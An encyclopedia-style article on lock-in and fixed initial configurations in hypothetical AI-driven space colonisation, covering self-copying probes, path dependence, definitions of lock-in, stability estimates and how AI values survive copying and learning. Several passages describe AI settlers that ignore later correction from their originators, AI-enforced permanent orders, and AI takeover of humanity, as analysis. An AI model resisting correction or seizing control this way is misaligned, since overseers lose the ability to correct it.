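# Lock-in and Fixed Initial Configurations in Long-Run Space Colonisation by AI

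## What AI-driven colonisation would fix at the start

AI-driven space colonisation is the hypothetical settlement of other star systems by spacecraft that carry artificial intelligence and machinery instead of people. In the simplest case, a single probe coasts for decades or centuries, brakes as it nears a star and lands on an asteroid. It carries general-purpose tools for mining and manufacture and an AGI (artificial general intelligence), an AI system that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a given human. The AGI spreads out solar panels, extracts metal from the rock and uses it to build more panels, better tools and eventually factories. After some decades the star has an industry around it, and the factories start building new probes for stars farther away.

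Nobody has built such a probe. The case interests philosophers and AI researchers because everything that later develops around the star would descend from one small cargo. The settlers (the agents, AI or human, that a probe establishes in a star system, and their successors) begin with goals that somebody chose for them and with an initial set of territory and rules. If nothing later displaces these, a few decisions made before launch could still shape the system millions or billions of years later. That would be a case of lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

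### How a self-copying probe works

Engineers call such a craft a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of self-copying machines. Its core is a universal constructor, a machine that can build many different things, including more universal constructors. A small payload can therefore build a colony on site instead of carrying one across space. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) points out that a starship with human couples, a database and an onboard factory would already qualify, but it would weigh thousands of tonnes.

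Machines have an easier journey than people. A human colony needs life support, medicine, heavy shielding and a working society for the whole trip, whereas a machine can lie dormant, and its builders can send many and accept that most will fail. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, gives figures for a slow probe. At 1% of the speed of light, a 10-kilogram probe carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, crosses 100 light-years in roughly 10,000 years and could cross the galaxy's disc in about 10 million years. It does not have to copy itself perfectly. Ivliev estimates that if each successful probe produces two or three successors from local material and some spare parts from older outposts, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

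A probe needs AI because nobody on Earth can steer it. Even at the nearest star, it would wait more than eight years for an answer from Earth. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, regards self-copying machinery as a near-term prospect and holds that a probe cannot function without sufficiently capable AI, though its designers should limit what else that AI can do. So the choice of what kind of agent to send arises at the design stage.

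Present industry is a long way from this, although companies have begun to announce some of the technology it would need. Ivliev lists SpaceX's June 2026 design for a satellite that runs AI computation in orbit, planned for a constellation of up to a million satellites, and a longer-range vision of making solar panels on the Moon. Both are commercial targets, and neither is a factory that can build more factories.

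### From Mercury to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote what is still the most detailed plan for settlement on the largest scale. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe so large and old shows no sign of aliens. They asked what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly build. Their plan depends mainly on two assumptions, that people will eventually be able to reproduce under their own control anything that nature does, and that machines will be able to take over any task a person can perform.

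Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with dismantling Mercury. Machines lay out one square kilometre of solar panels there and use the power to mine rock, which they turn into solar collectors and launch into orbit around the Sun. These collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. The plan assumes that a third of the captured sunlight reaches Mercury as usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, that half of the planet can be made into collectors, and that each batch takes five years to process and place. Under these assumptions, one square kilometre of collectors gathers enough energy in five years to lift the metal for several hundred more. Dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material removed in the last four years.

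A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its output. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at the planet's distance from the Sun, comes to about 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. The collectors could be far thinner than that, so Mercury could supply enough material.

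The swarm then powers the launchers, which could be coilguns, long rows of electromagnets that accelerate a projectile. Because the launchers stay behind, each probe carries fuel only for braking, but that fuel still makes up nearly all of its mass. In the main design, the replicator, the part that must arrive and copy itself, weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Stopping it from half the speed of light with a nuclear fission rocket requires a 35-tonne probe. The paper analyses four ways of stopping and gives how long the whole swarm would have to power the launchers.

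| Braking method | Probe mass with a 30 g replicator | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
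| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours in the title is the launch time in the fusion case. It excludes the three decades of building and the journey, which lasts billions of years for distant galaxies. The figure also depends heavily on the 30-gram payload. Armstrong and Sandberg defend that weight by pointing to acorns, which weigh about one gram and grow into oaks, and to data storage dense enough to hold the AI and its blueprints in a few grams. Their upper limit is a 500-tonne replicator, from a design the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980, that would take 500 years to copy itself. With that payload the launches would take centuries or millennia, which is far longer than six hours but still short on the timescales considered here.

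The paper describes two other assumptions as more fragile, the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. At these speeds a single grain can destroy a probe. For one probe to arrive, the senders must launch about R = e^(dAρ) of them, where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. At 99% of light speed and the greatest reachable distance, R is about 31, which the plan rounds up to 40 probes per galaxy. Because R grows exponentially with ρ, ten times as much dust would push it above 700 trillion. Settlement would then stop at the small group of galaxies around our own. The stars of the Milky Way would still be reachable, since trips between them can be much slower.

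Armstrong and Sandberg's colonisation plan needs only two or three generations of replicators, which is its most important feature for the question of early choices. A replicator travels directly to another galaxy, builds a swarm there and sends probes to nearly every star at once. In science fiction, by contrast, colonies usually found other colonies in short hops, with thousands of generations between the home world and the frontier. In the extreme version of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, only two steps separate the original culture from all of its colonies, so whatever the senders load into the first probes has little opportunity to change gradually before it reaches the last star.

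### Why settlement might come soon after AGI

The 2013 plan sets no date for settlement to start. It assumes humans could plausibly have AI and self-copying machines within the next few millennia. The claim that settlement might start much sooner comes from later work on AI.

MacAskill (2025) estimated in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each would carry an AGI and nano-scale robots, which would build an industrial base and a radio telescope array to receive further instructions. The version in Forethought's collected series, *Better Futures*, cites Armstrong and Sandberg in a footnote to this passage, so the estimate is better read as a restatement of theirs than as independent support.

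MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a lower figure: bringing 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of light speed would take less than a minute of the Sun's total output. This is correct at perfect efficiency, where it would take about 14 seconds. The 24 minutes in the table is for 16 times as many probes of the same mass and speed, and assumes that the collectors and launchers waste five sixths of the energy. A one-kilogram probe also has no braking rocket, so it would need some other way to stop. The lower figure is therefore a minimum, but the energy needed could be hundreds of times higher and still be small for a civilisation that owned a Dyson swarm.

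The reason to expect a long wait is therefore a lack of technology and industry, not of energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AGI could quickly supply the missing technology and industry. In their model, a century of technological progress within ten years would require research effort to rise roughly 600-fold by the end of the decade. In their cautious scenario, which starts when AI research effort matches that of humans, effort rises ten-million-fold. They accept that experiments, laboratories and machinery would slow progress, but still judge a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

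Rapid industrial growth would follow, through the same feedback as in the disassembly of Mercury. Human labour limits growth today, because more machines need more people to run them. Once AI and robots can do that work, factories can build more factories. In one illustration from the paper, a set of automated factories that can copy itself in two years spends three quarters of its capacity on doing so, and the stock doubles about every two and a half years. Most of the Sun's energy goes unused in space, which would soon be a reason to move industry there, and settlement of other stars could begin not long afterwards. Each of these steps is uncertain. If they all happen, the people and AI systems in power around the arrival of AGI would set the terms of colonisation, with little time to think them over.

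### The four parts of an initial configuration

The initial configuration consists of the agent designs, numbers of copies, resource holdings and governing rules in place when space settlement begins. Each part can vary independently of the others.

Agent design covers what the settlers want and how they think. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers can choose their preferences. A designer could, for example, build settlers that endorse a particular ruler, who would then need no police to keep them loyal.

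The number of copies matters because software is easy to copy, so the same design could make up a tiny share of the population in one configuration and nearly all of it in another. MacAskill gives the example of Joseph Stalin, who in the 1950s had to govern through other people. With an AI that closely imitated his personality, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

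Resources are the matter, energy and territory that each party holds, most importantly star systems. Under a finders-keepers rule, star systems would go to whoever is powerful enough to launch first, perhaps the winner of a race to build a Dyson swarm. An auction would give them to whoever is richest when it is held.

Rules determine what settlers may do to one another and who decides. They could be a constitution that an AGI enforces. In the version MacAskill describes, the AGI commands or supervises all military and police machines, keeps copies of itself in many places, and periodically has its original version reloaded to check that its successors still follow the constitution.

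### The argument in four premises

An early choice could lose its effect in several ways. The settlers might gradually change into something else, or a stronger rival might evict them. People at home might notice the mistake and correct it. Or every society, wherever it began, might end up in much the same condition, so that the choice mattered only for a while. The argument for lasting effects denies each of these in turn:

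1. Settlers can preserve their design. Digital minds do not age, and they can store their goals as data and check each copy against the original.
2. Whoever takes a star system first can keep it. An attacker has to cross light-years of space to reach a defender who is already at home there.
3. Later correction often cannot arrive, or the settlers will not obey it. No message travels faster than light, cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach, and settlers whose goals conflict with a new order have a reason to ignore it.
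4. Different starting points lead to different ends. Settlers with other goals, numbers, holdings or rules would build a different society and would not later converge on the same one.

If all four are true, choices about the initial configuration have very long-lasting effects, perhaps for as long as anyone lives in the colonised systems.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the fullest case for the first premise in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of values without loss, and to build institutions that faithfully pursue those values until something external stops them. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Human-level AI would be enough for this, without superintelligence (AI far more capable than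 any human in nearly every field). They focus on a single dominant institution, but their examples of lock-in include independent groups that send out waves of colonists in different directions until coordination among them becomes permanently impossible.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe their claims as mostly about "feasibility as opposed to likelihood". They leave open the possibility that almost nobody would choose to build an institution that its own founders could not later change, and the possibility that most people would come to similar views about what is good after enough reflection.

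MacAskill goes further and argues that events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have lasting effects. He thinks such effects would arise by default with star systems. If defenders have a strong advantage, the first owners keep what they have unless they give it away or trade it, so nobody needs to intend a permanent order. But MacAskill, too, says he is not confident that these events, including widespread settlement of space, will happen.

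## Path dependence, stability and lock-in

Economists call an outcome path dependent when it depends on small early events and could have been different had they gone otherwise. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of an island where cars arrive more or less all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. A driver does better on the side that most others use. At first the traffic is mixed, but once one side happens to get far enough ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, everyone moves over to it. Nobody could have predicted the result from the drivers' preferences, since they had none, and the side that won need not be the better one.

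### Increasing returns and the keyboard

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, *Economic Journal*, 1989) presents a formal model in which buyers choose between two technologies, A and B. They arrive one at a time in random order and keep whatever they choose. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. A buyer who prefers B will therefore choose A if A's lead is big enough.

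Suppose that once one of two technologies is ten purchases ahead, every later buyer chooses it. Until then, each buyer is equally likely to choose either one. It takes 100 purchases on average for one technology to get ten ahead. A technology that is five ahead has a 75% chance of getting there first.

If technologies become less attractive as they become more popular, buyers turn instead to whichever one is behind, and the market ends up evenly split regardless of the order in which buyers arrive. Hydroelectric power, for instance, becomes more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites. Whether the effects of early events last in Arthur's model therefore depends on the type of feedback, and cannot be inferred just from how important the events were at the time.

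*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) presents the typewriter keyboard as a real case of path dependence. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys by trial and error so that the typebars would jam less often, and the arms maker Remington took on the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had no more than about 5,000 typewriters with this layout, and rival designs that could not jam were coming onto the market. The inventors of touch typing then adapted their method to Remington's keyboard.

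David names three conditions that turned this small lead into a standard. First, a keyboard was of little use without typists who knew it. Second, each new QWERTY typist or machine made the whole system cheaper for the next user. Third, typists could not easily relearn, but manufacturers could cheaply change their keys, so they adapted their machines to the typists. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY just as the engineering reason for it disappeared. David thought this was the wrong standard. He cited US Navy experiments of the 1940s, in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days.

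### The objection from Liebowitz and Margolis

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that this literature runs together claims of very different strength. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- First degree: an early choice has lasting effects, but nothing better was available.
- Second degree: the choice turns out worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time.
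- Third degree: people end up with the worse option although a better one was known and feasible, either then or now.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that lasting effects and honest mistakes are common, but they deny that markets often stay with a mistake that somebody could profitably correct. In one of Arthur's numerical examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, although B is better for everyone once there are more than thirty adopters. Arthur concludes that the market goes to A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B who knows these figures can pay early adopters to choose B and recover the money from later ones.

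Their own example is the video recorder, where an early lead did not save a product that buyers liked less. Sony brought out its Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. VHS, a rival format with a larger cassette and a longer recording time, went on sale in the United States in the summer of 1977. It outsold Beta within months and led by more than two to one by mid-1979.

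Two later studies reached different conclusions that can both be true. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets in 2009 to see how often people stay with an inferior product, and found no cases, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) used probability theory and electronic searches to test stories about the keyboard's origin, and found strong support for the view that its development depended on particular historical circumstances. The laboratory result concerns third-degree path dependence, while Kay's concerns whether history could have gone another way.

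The argument about space colonies requires only the weaker claim. If settlers with different goals would build different kinds of society, the starting point matters, even if each society is efficient by its own standards. Market correction would also be hard to reproduce between stars. Markets correct mistakes because buyers can switch, someone can profit by persuading them to, and both sides measure gains in the same currency. Settlers designed with unusual goals might see nothing to correct.

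David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extends path dependence from products to organisations and rules. Shared experience gives people matching expectations, so they can coordinate without a central authority. An organisation's channels and codes for passing on information are like machinery that lasts for decades. A later reformer would have to replace both the expectations and these channels and codes.

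### What an urn shows about small beginnings

The Pólya urn is a simple model for calculating how much the beginning of a process affects its outcome. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. After many draws, the share of red balls settles and hardly changes again.

Chance determines where it settles. In the first four draws, the probability of three reds followed by a blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. The probability of a blue followed by three reds is also 1/20 (1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5). Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, points out that all orders that give the same totals are equally likely. Three reds and a blue can come in four orders, so the probability of that total is 4/20, or one fifth. The probabilities of drawing no reds, one, two or four are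 also one fifth each.

For n draws, the chance of exactly r reds is the number of possible orders times the chance of each:

n!/(r!(n − r)!) × r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1)

Since r has cancelled out, every total is equally likely. In the long run, the share of red is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so an urn is as likely to end up near 90% red as near half red.

If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and follows the same rule, the long-run share of red stays near one half, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so about 19 urns in 20 end up between 43% and 57% red. For m balls of each colour the standard deviation is 1/(2√(2m + 1)), which is 29 points when m is 1 and 11 points when m is 10. The spread is smaller in larger urns because each draw changes the share less. If the first ball drawn is red, the expected final share of red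 rises from 50% to 67% when the urn starts with one ball of each colour, but only to 50.25% when it starts with 100 of each.

The starting point matters no less in a large urn. If the urn starts with 150 red balls and 50 blue, the share of red ends near 75%, give or take about three points, so the initial mixture predictably persists. In the small urn, chance in the first few draws has an equally lasting but unpredictable effect. The long-run makeup of a colony therefore reflects its founders' choices if the founding population is large, and early accidents if it is tiny.

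The long-run share of each colour in an urn depends on the type of feedback, so Pólya's urn is not a forecast for any real population. In Page's balancing urn, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, and the share always returns to one half, whatever the first draws were. If feedback is stronger than in Pólya's urn, so that a colour's advantage grows faster than its share, one colour eventually takes over almost completely, as in Arthur's market. Applying any of these models to settlers first requires knowing which kind of feedback governs them.

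### Three definitions of lock-in

Economists usually mean something bad by lock-in. According to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, people are always locked in to eating, breathing and remaining in the solar system, but economists reserve the term for being stuck with a worse option or shut out of a better one. Writers on the far future also apply it to good things that someone might want to lock in, such as basic human rights. They disagree about what other conditions lock-in must meet.

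The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change", a definition that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote. It is close to the everyday meaning of the word.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject this wording because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change and what options they have, which is often hard to decide. Suppose an AI fully controls a star system and could easily rewrite the system's laws, but its designers built it to dislike that idea. It is unclear whether changing the laws is possible in that case. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore define lock-in only in terms of probabilities. A feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial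 probability afterwards. If four ideologies each had a 25% chance of prevailing before a war, and one has a 97% chance after it, the war was a lock-in event.

MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but thinks it shows why "lock-in" is an awkward term. The word suggests a condition that arises and then stays, whereas the definition requires only that an event settle much of what will eventually happen. He gives the example of whether the United States or China becomes dominant after the invention of superintelligence. The winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, yet the long-run future might still differ depending on who won. He adds that there is no sharp line between lock-in and milder path dependence, because nobody has defined "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction.

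He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", and sets three conditions for it. The effect could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently. It lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan. And it predictably changes the expected value of the future, so that someone today has a reason to prefer one outcome. If red balls stood for something valuable, the 150–50 urn would meet the third condition, but the urn with one ball of each colour would not, at least before the first draw.

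### Hard cases

The three definitions agree about a dictatorship that nobody, including the dictator, can alter, but they differ about one whose ruler could change course and never will. Under Ord's wording, the second society does not seem locked in, because its ruler could still transform it. MacAskill regards it as one of the central cases the concept should cover, and it meets his conditions if someone else might have come to power. It also meets the definition based on uncertainty if a well-informed observer could tell that the ruler's mind will not change. This case is likely to be the usual one for AI settlers, because software that can edit its own goals can always, strictly speaking, change them.

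MacAskill uses the example of a society that swings between boom and bust forever to argue against another natural definition, on which a society is locked in if its present state is very likely to persist. Neither phase lasts, but the range of possible futures has become very narrow, and the cycle itself is locked in. Ord's wording can also count this as lock-in, but only if we decide that the cycle, rather than the level of prosperity, is the key aspect of that civilisation's future.

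A society might spend centuries thinking about its values and reach conclusions it is unlikely to give up, though it would still listen to a good argument. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their definition does not distinguish this society from one that rashly froze its founders' first guess, because little uncertainty remains in either. Ord's wording distinguishes them better, because the reflective society can still change. MacAskill's first condition also raises the question of whether the conclusions depended on the path. If every society that reflected for long enough would have reached them, the course of the discussion made no lasting difference, though the decision to reflect may have made a large one.

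Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use extinction as their first example of a lock-in event. Extinction would ensure that humans never exist again, but would only partly determine whether this part of the universe stays empty. MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that if humans died out but most other mammals did not, another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. Even if all life on Earth ended, or intelligence never evolved again, he puts the chance that aliens would someday settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If the replacement civilisations were just as good as ours, he suggests, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than it first appears.

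The last case is a galaxy of independent colonies that can no longer form a joint government. This is lock-in even under Ord's wording, since no agent has the power to unite them. But only the absence of a common authority is fixed. Each colony's values may still be open, and the colonies may develop in different directions. A claim that a future is locked in should therefore specify which feature is fixed. Losing the chance of joint government would meet MacAskill's third condition only if unity would predictably have made the future better or worse.

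### How stable a configuration must be

Stability is a narrower notion than lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. They mean the probability that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, though even this observer could not predict the weather centuries ahead. This makes it meaningful to say that an institution has a 50% chance of being very stable. A feature can also be stable against some causes of change and not others. A constitution might survive invasion, accident and rebellion but still change whenever citizens vote to amend it.

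A configuration is likely to last "a very long time" only if its chance of ending in any given year is very small. Suppose this chance is a constant, k. The chance of surviving t years is then (1 − k)^t, which is very nearly e^(−kt) for small k, and the expected duration is about 1/k years. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, e^(−kt) must equal one half when t is a billion, so k must be 0.693/1,000,000,000, or about 7 in 10 billion.

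| Yearly chance of ending | Expected duration | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion years | 99.9% | 37% |
| 7 in 10 billion | 1.4 billion years | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 100 billion years | more than 99.99% | 99% |

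Nobody knows k for an AI civilisation, and using a single best guess can be misleading. Suppose there is a 90% chance that k is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is one in 100 billion. The average k is then close to one in a million, which would make survival for a billion years seem almost impossible. The actual chance of survival is almost 10%, nearly all of it from the case where k is one in 100 billion. Over very long periods, the chance of survival depends mainly on how likely k is to be extremely small. Setting aside the possibility of meeting aliens, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and say that even a cautious reader should give this at least a 20% chance.

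The formula also means something different for one government than for many. A single government with a k of 7 in 10 billion has an even chance of lasting a billion years, and if it falls, everything it controls may change at once. Suppose instead that 100 billion star systems each have a configuration with that k, and that the configurations fail independently. About 70 would end in the first year, but close to half would remain after a billion years. Independence is a strong assumption, however. If all the settlers run copies of the same software, a single flaw could affect every star system.

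### Do early effects wash out?

These numbers strengthen a common objection, that the effects of anything we do now will disappear over long enough periods. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire about a century. An order with an expected lifespan of a century has a k of about 1 in 100, some 14 million times too high for an even chance of lasting a billion years.

Page sets out a theorem that makes the objection precise. Suppose a society can be in any of a finite number of conditions, and the chance of moving from one to another depends only on the present condition and never changes over time. If the society can get from every condition to every other, however unlikely the route, then the proportion of time it spends in each condition in the long run does not depend on where it started. History can affect what happens in every period without changing these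 long-run proportions.

Anyone who believes in permanent effects therefore has to deny one of the theorem's assumptions. Perhaps the probabilities of change will vary over time, or a society can enter some states but never leave them. It is easier to defend the claim that effects last a very long time, because the theorem puts no limit on how long the starting point's influence takes to fade. If a colony takes 100 billion years on average to leave its initial state, its starting point will eventually stop mattering, but by then the Sun and most stars like it will have stopped shining. Under MacAskill's second condition, effects need to last only for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.

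MacAskill replies that the chances of change may not stay the same, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but then settles in a slot. Past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval if its causes can end, and he thinks several of them can. People lost control of the future because they died, could not determine their children's values, and had no institution that would reliably pursue their goals after their deaths. AI might remove all three limits. New inventions also disrupt the existing order, but that would stop at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which all major technologies have been invented.

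Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reach a similar view by asking why states have fallen. They list foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and internal rebellion. Each of these causes could weaken or disappear. A world government would have no foreign enemies, for example, and a regime served by loyal AI could not lose the support of its army. But it is hard to say how much each cause has contributed. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that without ageing the average dictator would have held power for only four more years. If Sandberg is right, immortality alone would lower k very little, and the reply depends on removing several causes together.

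There is also a statistical reason to expect upheaval to end. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a highly stable condition, it will probably enter one sooner or later. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the yearly chance of leaving again is 1 in a billion, the society would spend more than 99.99% of its time in stable conditions. This is a good argument that a society will eventually become stable, but not that choices made around the first launches will determine which stable condition it enters, since it might go through thousands of years of change first.

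MacAskill also challenges the many people who doubt that we can improve the far future but still think it important to stop AI from seizing control. An AI that disempowered humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who calls that a long-term disaster accepts that an event this century can predictably change what kind of civilisation exists for ages afterwards. It is then hard to rule out similar effects from the choice between two human governments. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover.

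The roulette wheel comparison is less favourable to his third condition, because although the ball comes to rest, the croupier cannot choose where. Early choices about space could also have permanent effects that nobody can foresee, in which case we would have no reason to prefer one choice to another. The effects of an initial configuration should be somewhat easier to foresee than those of most historical events, because its designers would specify much of it in writing and could send out billions of copies. This makes it more like the urn with 150 red balls and 50 blue than the urn with one of each, as long as the copies keep the original's goals.

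## Whether an agent's values survive copying and learning

Settlers keep their original goals only if the description of those goals stays undamaged, their programs run without error, and they still apply the goals as intended after learning things that nobody knew at launch. Engineers can already make storage and computation about as reliable as anyone could want. Nobody knows how to guarantee the third condition, so most of the disagreement about whether settlers can preserve their design is about learning.

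### Storing and copying a description of values

A written constitution leaves out most of what its authors thought. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of the Bible, which records too little of its authors' thinking for us to know how they would have judged the moral dilemmas that new technology raises. With AGI, founders could instead store a whole mind, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AI that has discussed at length with them how their goals apply in unusual cases. Later generations could then ask it about situations the founders never considered.

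On a computer, such a mind is a long string of bits (zeros and ones), and radiation or wear will occasionally flip one. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and trust the majority. If each copy has a probability p of being wrong about a given bit, then the majority of three copies is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For small p this is about 3p², so an error rate of 1 in 1,000 becomes 3 in a million. With five copies it is about 10p³, and the same error rate becomes 1 in 100 million.

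Three copies would be far too few to preserve a stored mind for a billion years. Suppose that each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year, that machines repair all copies once a year by majority vote, and that the mind takes up 125 terabytes (10¹⁵ bits). With three copies, about 3 billion bits would be wrong after the first year. With 25 copies, the chance that any bit goes wrong in a billion years is about 5 in a billion. The number of copies can stay small because every two extra copies make a wrong majority hundreds of times less likely.

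Even 25 full copies use far more storage than necessary. Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem, published in 1948, implies that for long enough messages, a fixed percentage of extra storage can make the chance of error arbitrarily small. The minimum is 1/(1 − H) stored bits for each bit of the message, where H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) and p is the chance that a bit flips. If p is 1 in 1,000, H is about 0.011, and in principle 1.2% more storage is enough. The theorem does not show how to construct such a code, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that the best codes now come close to the limit. The same mathematics applies to sending a file to another star and to storing it, since in both cases bits can flip between writing and reading.

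Living things evolve partly because cells make mistakes when they copy DNA. AI settlers that check every copy of their software against the original would pass on almost no such mistakes, so their goals would not mutate the way genes do.

### Reliable computation from unreliable parts

A fault during a calculation can produce a wrong answer, which a good storage system will then preserve. In the 1950s von Neumann worked out how to get reliable results from unreliable components. In the simplest scheme, several machines perform each step of the calculation separately, and the most common answer becomes the input to the next step.

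This takes little extra computation. A longer calculation has more opportunities to fail, so each step has to be more reliable. Each added machine cuts the error rate by a constant factor, so a calculation of w operations needs a number of machines per operation that grows only with the logarithm of w, for a total of about w log w operations. Going from a billion operations to a billion billion only doubles the redundancy each one needs.

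All of these methods require errors to be independent. No code can recover the data if a meteor destroys a computer that holds every copy. Suppose that, besides the ordinary 1 in 1,000 chance of a flipped bit, there is a 1 in a million chance each year that one event ruins every copy at once. Three copies then fail at a rate of about 4 in a million per year. With 25 copies the rate falls to about 1 in a million, and adding more copies doesn't lower it further. At that rate, the data has practically no chance of lasting a billion years.

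The copies therefore have to be far apart if they are to fail independently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose spreading them across the Earth and eventually across space, and replacing any that are destroyed. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then remove them all. Distance does not protect against a design flaw, because identical copies would all share it.

The methods also require information to be digital. A machine can recognise a slightly disturbed 1 and restore it exactly, but it cannot distinguish a slightly disturbed analogue voltage from an intended one. This requirement is easy to meet, because almost all AI runs on digital hardware today and digital machines can imitate analogue ones to any desired precision.

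### How correct learning can change goals

Error correction ensures that a machine does what its program specifies. If the program includes learning, the machine may acquire different goals without any malfunction. Settlers must learn, since they have to build an industry around a star nobody has visited and deal with whatever happens there.

An AI's values could change as it learns if they are not separate from its other knowledge. An AI that stored its goals in a separate file could learn any number of facts without changing them. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and they shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if an AGI's values were like this, it would be hard to be confident that new experiences would never change them. They add that evolution probably gave humans changeable goals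 because these were useful to our ancestors, and that designers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could leave out most of the causes of such change.

Critics have pointed out that an AI with a separate goal file would not need elaborate safeguards, because simple error correction would preserve the file. Lock-in would then be the default for any such AI unless its goals included a willingness to be corrected. The critics are right about preserving the file, and the institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe are mainly for AI whose values and knowledge are mixed together. But the goals in even a perfectly preserved file have to refer to things in the world, and the AI's understanding of those things can change.

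An AI's ontology is its model of what the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an AI adopts a better model that lacks things its goals refer to. De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not fundamental and have no sharp boundaries, it still has this goal, but the goal no longer has a clear meaning.

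De Blanc suggests translating the goal by matching the old model to the new one. Each model consists of a set of hidden states, the probabilities of moving between them after each action, and the probabilities of each observation in each state. A computer searches for a mapping from new states to old ones, and another in the opposite direction, that make the two models' predictions as similar as possible. The agent then gives each new state the value of the old state or states it maps to.

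He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best mapping in ten runs matched the two ends correctly, the second cell to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It split the middle cell about evenly between the old second and third. With this mapping, the agent still goes to the right-hand end.

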